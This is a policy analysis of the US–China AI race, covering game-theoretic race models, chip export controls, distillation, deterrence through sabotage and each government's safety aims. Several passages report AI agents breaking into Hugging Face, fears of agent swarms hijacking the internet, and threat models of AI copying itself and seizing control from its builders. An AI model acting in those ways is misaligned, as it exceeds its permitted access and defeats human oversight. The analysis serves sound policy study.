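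If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and it values that more if it hates to see a rival succeed. But it also adds risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams and *µ* is the importance of capability relative to safety. If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With *µ* at 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team race reduces the chance to zero.

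If the two fully hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. On this model, an exchange of information that showed Washington and Beijing exactly how close they were could be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy also damages trust and makes agreements harder to reach. By contrast, in a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms that face a common danger choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in the Oxford model choose once and have no agreement to protect, whereas rivals who have agreed to go slowly need to notice if one of them speeds up.

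Race models differ on whether the danger is shared. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback hurts only the developer that ignored safety. That assumption fits a company whose product fails, but not an epidemic, in which one country's haste also harms a country that was careful.

### A worked example

In this illustrative game with invented numbers, two countries each choose to be careful or to rush. Each country values winning the race at 100, its rival winning at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If only one country rushes, it wins 90% of the time. Otherwise, both are equally likely to win.

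Leaving catastrophe aside, even odds are worth (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70 to each country. If only one country rushes, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and its careful rival can expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. Multiplying each figure by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the country's expected result. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, so each can expect 0.98 × 70 = 68.6. The table shows one country's expected result under three beliefs about how dangerous rushing is.

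| Chance of catastrophe: one rusher / two rushers | Rival is careful: be careful | Rival is careful: rush | Rival rushes: be careful | Rival rushes: rush | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 30% | 68.6 | 0.85 × 94 = 79.9 | 0.85 × 46 = 39.1 | 0.70 × 70 = 49 | Rushing, whatever the rival does |
| 30% / 50% | 68.6 | 0.70 × 94 = 65.8 | 0.70 × 46 = 32.2 | 0.50 × 70 = 35 | Doing the same as the rival |
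| 30% / 60% | 68.6 | 0.70 × 94 = 65.8 | 0.70 × 46 = 32.2 | 0.40 × 70 = 28 | Care, whatever the rival does |

At 15% and 30%, both countries rush and get 49 each, although each would have had 68.6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Because each side gains by breaking its word, an agreement would need verification and some penalty for cheating.

At 30% and 50% there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries are careful and one where both rush. In each, neither country can do better by changing course alone. Being careful is the better choice only for a country that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Reassurance can therefore help a great deal, and a false alarm about the rival's intentions can do great harm.

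At 30% and 60%, each country is careful out of self-interest and needs no agreement at all.

Only the danger changes from row to row, while the prizes stay the same, so two governments that want the same things can be in different games depending on how risky they think rushing is. They can also disagree about which game they are in. If one believes the top row and the other the bottom row, the first rushes, while the second stays careful and expects a payoff of only 32.2. Evidence about the danger that both sides accept could therefore achieve more than a promise. The table does not show what either government now believes.

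Hostility can remove the incentive to slow down when the danger is high. If a leader thinks the rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe, and so values it at 0 instead of 40, even odds are worth 50, a lone rusher expects 90, and its careful rival expects 10. Rushing is then the better choice in every row. In the most dangerous row, rushing against a careful rival yields 0.70 × 90 = 63, compared with 0.98 × 50 = 49 for care. Against a rushing rival, it yields 0.40 × 50 = 20, compared with 0.70 × 10 = 7 for care.

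*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses a similar table for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They caution that only the order of the results matters, which is also true here. They say that supporters of racing assume a prisoner's dilemma, and they reply that racing raises the risks, that winning may be worth less than supporters think, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

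In the game, the two countries are also equals, but China is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were trailing chose unsafe development more readily, and that players responded to their opponent's previous move. This is a reason to doubt that a country far behind will become more careful, though governments may not behave like participants in an experiment.

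### Who is racing?

The models treat each country as a single player with one set of aims, but the companies in each country have aims of their own. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A company may rush to beat a competitor in the same city, whatever Beijing does. It may also want to slow down when its government does not. El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to follow.

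This weakens any prediction about what "the United States" or "China" will choose. It also shows that each government could reduce the risk before any foreign deal by holding its own companies to common safety rules, since five hostile teams were in far more danger than two in the Oxford model. But only the Chinese government can set those rules for Chinese companies.

A more basic objection is that the race is partly a story. Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. In The Wire China, he calls the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Some of the people promoting this narrative benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies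 promoting it in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and notes that the investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation.

A self-interested claim can still be true, and Chinese companies keep releasing models that come within months of the American frontier. But the argument for including China doesn't depend on there being a race. A Chinese model built to improve factories could still help someone attack a hospital, and its developer could still lose control of it. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that Beijing has other priorities, that is a reason not to rush, because such a rival is more likely to be careful. In the middle row of the table, believing that the rival is likely to be careful is enough to make care the better choice. The opposite belief, repeated often enough in Washington, would make rushing look sensible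 even if Beijing weren't racing.

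## Could the United States manage the risk by staying ahead?

The main alternative to an agreement with China is for the United States to keep a wide lead in AI, use part of that lead to work on safety, and negotiate later from a position of strength. Supporters put American primacy first, but many also take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

Supporters of staying ahead argue that a lead gives American companies time to test their models for safety. With a one-year lead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead, whereas if they were level with Chinese companies, every month of testing would put them behind. This approach requires no agreement with China or inspections of Chinese data centres, so it does not depend on Chinese compliance.

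Supporters also care who the leader is. In a July 2026 letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that the Chinese Communist Party or other governments could use American chips to gain permanent military superiority or to subject their own citizens to extreme repression, according to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," The Straits Times reported in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

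Finally, a lead may persuade China to negotiate. Bessent believes that Beijing is willing to discuss guardrails because it is behind. If the talks fail, the United States still has its lead, whereas a country that slowed down in the hope of a deal would have lost time it could not recover.

### A slowdown paid for with the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this strategy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then to improve very quickly. He argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, but a lead of one or two months would not. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets from Chinese spies and expected the government to eventually take charge of the work. Once an American victory looked certain, he suggested,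 Washington could offer Beijing a share of the benefits in return for accepting American terms.

That October, Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its rivals preferred to accept the bargain rather than keep competing.

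Amodei used to treat competition with China as a reason not to slow down, and said so at Davos in January 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

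Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures for doing this: restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access, and prevent the theft of trained models. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the American lead over three to five years.

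Amodei wants "an extra year or two" for safety work, but the lead he would use for it is only about four to nine months. The controls would need years to widen that lead, and the danger he describes could arrive within a year. The plan works better if an American slowdown would also delay the Chinese laboratories that copy American ones.

Trump accepted the goal of staying ahead but rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese companies that sell similar models more cheaply. This gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss Amodei's safety argument as a cover for containment, though it does not make him wrong.

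Amodei has since kept both halves of the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for American laws limiting how fast AI can improve itself, and for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

### How export controls work

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas or talent, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to these chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up.

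The United States began by restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rules did this partly by limiting how fast the chips could exchange data with one another. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, then made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes, the department replaced the connection limit with one on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also required licenses for sales to more countries to stop dealers from reselling chips to China.

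Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly, by preventing Chinese factories from making equally good chips. The controls depend on allies that make the tools. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* explains that the controls work only until China can make the tools at home.

Neither kind of control stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the few years to early 2025, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it served ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies.

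Washington has also loosened the controls on direct sales. It still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China but will license sales of the second-tier H200. In May 2026, Lawder reported for Reuters that about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy it. Few have bought any. Bessent told CNBC in November that there was "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported.

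### The rules of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, released a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

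A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of similar speed.

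The rule also covers chips a data centre already has if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chinese companies cannot avoid the rule by having someone else train or supply models for them, because using the computing power for that also requires a licence. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

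Suppliers must now ask about a data centre's customers and who owns them. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected data centres. Splitting the work this way would hinder training a large model, which needs its chips to work together, more than running a finished one. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. BIS had earlier urged Congress to give it power over remote access by law, and the House passed such a bill, but the Senate has not.

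### Copying through distillation

A Chinese company can also benefit from American chips without buying or renting any, by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In his July letter, Amodei argued that distilling a competitor's model lets Chinese companies build much better systems than their chips would normally allow, and so partly get around the controls.

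On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies may have acted "with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. Bessent told Congress that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

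The copied answers amount to billions of tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in a model's initial training. They would help more at a later stage, when a developer teaches the model to reason through problems and carry out tasks. So even if the accusation is true, much of the progress could be China's own. Chinese companies have also found ways to get more from limited computing power, for example by designing a more efficient attention mechanism, the component that relates the parts of a text to one another.

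The US government has punished few of the companies accused of distillation. As of September, the Trump administration had refrained from sanctioning companies it had found to be distilling systematically, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

### Do the controls slow China down?

The evidence that they do is strongest for computing power. The United States has many times as much of it as China, and China's own chipmakers are far from filling the gap. One analysis projects that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* reports those figures from a policy paper by Anthropic, which wants tighter controls.

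Money explains part of the difference, though. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage in Chinese laboratories to export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even without export controls, Chinese companies could not have bought nearly as many chips as American ones.

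The gap between US and Chinese models, however, has narrowed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told senators that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to "close significantly" by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). So China gained ground during the first two years of the controls, though nobody can observe whether it would have gained more without them.

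Critics add that the controls give China a reason to build the industry they are meant to hold back. If Chinese companies cannot rely on Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money and experience to improve its chips. Nvidia made a related argument for selling to China, that sales keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. The H200 was a partial test of both arguments. When Washington offered the chip, Beijing avoided it to protect its own chipmakers. Loosening the controls therefore did not restore China's dependence, and tightening them may add little to a drive for self-sufficiency that is already under way. The first controls may still have strengthened that drive.

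How much this matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up with American chip production in about ten years and to follow closely behind until then. If the dangerous period falls within the next five years, many American officials would accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the mid-2030s. If it comes later, China could by then no longer need anything the United States can withhold.

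### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Other strategists doubt that either country would let the other win. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. The reasoning has four steps:

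1. A country that built superintelligence first might dominate every other country, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would see either result as a threat to their survival.
3. AI projects are easy to damage, because they depend on large data centres, power supplies and staff whom a foreign government can recruit.
4. Each country therefore expects sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, and so does not make one.

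The sabotage could start with spying and with insiders who quietly spoil a training run, then escalate to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this situation already largely exists. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining how they would respond and by building data centres far from cities. They also oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence because it would invite an attack, even though its purpose would be to make such attacks irrelevant.

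This deterrence works only if a government knows when its rival has started a dangerous project. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a missile silo is visible from space, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Better software can also make a model more capable without any new construction. OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing at Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would have to notice sooner with less access. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

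The other difficulty is escalation. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and a cyberattack on its electricity supply could look like the start of a war. AI progress is also gradual, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify the risk of attacking it. Supporters can reply that quiet sabotage carries less risk of war and that even an uncertain threat makes an all-out bid less attractive. But sabotage may only delay a project, especially one with copies of its work elsewhere.

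MAIM also changes how a wide American lead looks to China. Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window". The paper cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that those companies use.

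### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman base a general argument against racing on this danger. They say a race to superintelligence makes sense only on the assumptions that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally. They draw three conclusions from these assumptions.

First, the race could cause a war, because a rational China that expected to lose permanently would have a strong reason to attack before the United States finished. Second, a system powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces could also overpower the people who built it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Third, whoever controlled such a system could use it at home as well as abroad, so a small group of officials or executives could threaten liberal democracy.

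Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint to winning, and that each would race only because it feared the other would. They call this a trust dilemma. It matches the middle row of the earlier worked example, where each country does best by doing the same as its rival. If each country could check the other's restraint, that could be enough to keep both careful.

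A supporter of primacy can reject the first assumption and argue that AI would bring a large but not decisive advantage. China would then have less reason to start a war. But the United States could also survive finishing second, and Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" would be false. A supporter who is unsure whether the advantage would be decisive is harder to answer. A government that sees a one-in-five chance of a decisive advantage might want a lead as insurance, without holding all the beliefs that make the race so dangerous.

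A one-year lead would give American developers more time to keep control of their systems than a close race would, which weakens the second of Katzke and Futerman's conclusions. But the wider the lead, the more China has to fear from waiting, which strengthens the first. Staying ahead therefore lowers the risk of an accident but raises the risk of attack, unless Washington can convince Beijing that it will not use its lead to dominate.

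The trust dilemma also depends on both governments believing in the danger. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September, according to The New Indian Express. A leader who believed that would see little reason to prefer mutual restraint to winning.

### A bargaining chip or a barrier?

The United States has already traded some of its controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). China can also apply pressure, because American industry needs its rare earths, metals used in products such as missiles and drones. Trump acknowledged the connection in November, when he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company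 suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026).

In these cases Washington was protecting its trade relations with China. There is no public sign that it has offered to relax a control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety. Offering H200s would probably achieve little, since Beijing does not want its companies to buy them. Offering access to rented chips might achieve more, because Chinese companies have sought it. Washington could also withdraw that access if China broke its word, whereas it cannot take back chips already sold. The November rule would allow such a trade, since BIS can grant licences.

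The controls have not prevented talks. The Straits Times reported that Beijing opposed the November rule and threatened countermeasures the next day. Xi still met Trump on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and called for coordination on AI safety. China gives up very little by agreeing to regular meetings and incident alerts, so it can accept them while objecting to the controls.

Mutual limits would be much harder. A cap on AI capabilities would ask China to stop while it was behind, and China would take the export controls as a sign that Washington meant to keep it there. If Washington also promised to keep the controls whatever China did, Beijing would gain no chips by agreeing to a cap, and its only reason to accept would be its own fear of a catastrophe. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial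 framing makes good outcomes less likely. Washington could keep the controls and still tell Beijing which of them it would relax and in exchange for what, but it has not yet done so in public.

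## What do the two governments want, and what divides them?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what it would want in return for cooperating on AI safety. The evidence about their aims comes from what their leaders say, what they require of their own companies and what they refuse. The requirements are the strongest evidence, because a government gives up far more by imposing a rule that slows its best companies than by making a speech.

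### China

Xi Jinping's public position on AI hardly changed during 2026. He told Trump in Washington, and again in Shenzhen, that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should guard against its risks together. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took his September remarks as a sign of some openness to limits, in contrast with Trump. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese summary of the Oval Office talks, in which Xi also urged the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He was probably talking about export controls as well as safety, since the United States guards against China largely by withholding chips.

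Chinese security officials also worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fears that its misuse could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti (*Китай отговори*, 2026). He called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, the Los Angeles Times reported (*Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, 2026).

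China's compulsory rules reflect the political part of that list. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. They must also keep out content that the state considers subversive. Trump was therefore wrong to tell Fox News that "China doesn't have guardrails" and that "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). He was partly right, though, because no court or legislature in China could stop Xi from changing the rules.

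On catastrophic risk, China relies more on guidance. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version included the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and set out a way to grade risks. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

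China's AI safety institutions are also new. In February 2025, several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that acts as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that it had mainly represented China in discussions abroad. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed voluntary safety commitments. Carnegie's Scott Singer thought these resembled the promises Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

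It is hard to tell how well the companies have kept their word. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found in its 2025 survey that leading Chinese developers published little about tests for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, though they may have run tests without publishing them. British testers later found that DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused to help with cyberattacks, which suggests that at least one signatory had not made strong safeguards a condition of release.

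Beijing refuses to slow down at another country's request. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower AI development, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to Vesti, Chinese leaders see domestic regulation and the international AI race as separate matters, and are not inclined to accept outside limits on development.

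### Concern, or a route to chips and standing?

There are two common readings of this record. The first is that Chinese leaders are worried about losing control of AI. The framework's warning about AI seizing control was addressed to Chinese developers and regulators, and it appeared before any summit where Beijing could have used it in bargaining. The Communist Party is also determined to keep political control, which gives it its own reason to fear a technology that might escape control.

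On the other reading, Beijing uses safety as a respectable way to ask for other things. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen* summarises its aims as more access to technology and more influence over how that technology is governed. Xi has also proposed a world AI organisation, which Chinese officials would like to base in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that, after the September summit, Guo called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" but also wanted the UN to have a central role. China can expect more support for its views in the UN than in Washington.

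Trump put it more harshly after the September summit, telling reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News. This is hard to reconcile with Beijing's response to Amodei, who had proposed that American laboratories slow down, an idea China dismissed. But Amodei had tied the slowdown to tighter chip controls, so it is unclear how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown without them.

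A government may sincerely fear loss of control and also use that fear to ask for chips. Beijing could give stronger evidence of concern if it required companies to test for dangerous abilities before publishing a model's weights and asked for nothing in return. The guidance and voluntary commitments described above do not require such tests.

### The United States

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it, Stan reported. Two days later, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can deter criminals who use AI, but they offer weak protection against humans losing control of AI itself. No human ordered the agents to break in at Hugging Face, so it is not obvious whom prosecutors would charge.

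By November, after his party had lost the midterm elections, Trump sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" in the race with China. He claimed that Chinese companies face no comparable rules. China does regulate its AI companies, and his condition would be easier to meet if he accepted that. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* noted that he also seemed open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

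Other officials describe the danger more specifically. According to The Express Tribune, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that later talks with China could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are two of the main routes to catastrophe, and Bessent raised them while the president was still resisting new rules at home.

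Washington's requirements for American companies are harder to establish. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a compulsory licence. Because the threshold depends on cyber ability, the framework could exclude a model that was ordinary at hacking but unusually good at biology.

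Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

In practice the government has gone well beyond asking. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited for official approval before launching it broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank, a liberal critic of Trump, concedes that another administration might have acted in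 much the same way against Mythos.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for its release so that Congress can use it in writing a law. While the framework remains secret, Chinese officials cannot match its rules, and American diplomats cannot cite it as proof that American companies accept limits.

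### The White House Accord

The most visible American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking;
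- give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outsider assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

The clause on hacking covers the kind of behaviour OpenAI's agents showed in July, and outside assessment would be better than companies assessing themselves. But the promises are voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or set testing method. Whether a company passes could therefore depend on how hard its audit is. None of the four promises requires companies to report incidents to the government, so the accord does not create the domestic reporting duty that the planned US–China incident channel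 would need.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until that happens, the accord is much like the Chinese commitments of December 2024. Each government relies heavily on promises from its own industry to manage catastrophic risk.

Further rules may come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The group has 120 days to review the risks and existing laws, so its findings should arrive around the start of February 2027. Clayton has already rejected a pause and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Liability law compensates victims after the harm, so it would be of little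 use in a pandemic.

Washington also refuses to share its lead. "I'm not looking to open it up," Trump said in September, claiming the United States was at least a year ahead and perhaps two, CBS News reported. Most measurements put the lead at four to nine months. His refusal does not have to prevent the exchange on testing that Bessent wants, because a government can explain how it tests a model without handing over the model. But it may make officials more cautious when they decide whether a particular test gives away too much.

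American motives are open to the same suspicion as Chinese ones. China's commerce ministry accuses Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times. On that view, the United States wants talks to calm its rival while chip controls hold it back. Bessent's remarks about negotiating while ahead support part of this view, but they do not show that his concern about runaway agents is insincere.

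Congress tends to be more hostile to China than Trump is, and the hostility is bipartisan. In 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and in 2025 the committee called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. Congress can also forbid cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government unless the agency certifies that the work carries no security risk. A similar clause in a budget bill could stop American AI testers from meeting their Chinese counterparts.

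### Taiwan and chips

Taiwan is the dispute most likely to end cooperation suddenly. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations, and Trump replied that his country did not support "Taiwan independence", according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing suspended a military hotline over Taiwan in 2022, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to the island.

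This has not stopped the two governments from reaching agreements in calm periods, as they did three times in 2026. But a large arms sale could close the incident channel before anyone has used it.

Chip controls cause more constant friction. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to frontier computing power. But Chinese officials have kept talking, even after the November rule on remote access.

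Trump treats the timing of the chip controls as negotiable. Asked about tougher limits before his trip, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He has also suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. So the chip dispute does little to stop meetings or alerts, though it would be a much bigger obstacle to mutual limits.

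### Espionage

American fear of Chinese spying reached the top of the AI industry in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after The New York Times reported his relationship with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "a smear". Before he resigned, Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

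Whatever the truth of that case, it makes contact with Chinese counterparts a greater career risk. It also comes on top of the American accusation that Chinese companies copied US models on a large scale. Incident alerts are also risky because they can reveal which safeguards failed. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

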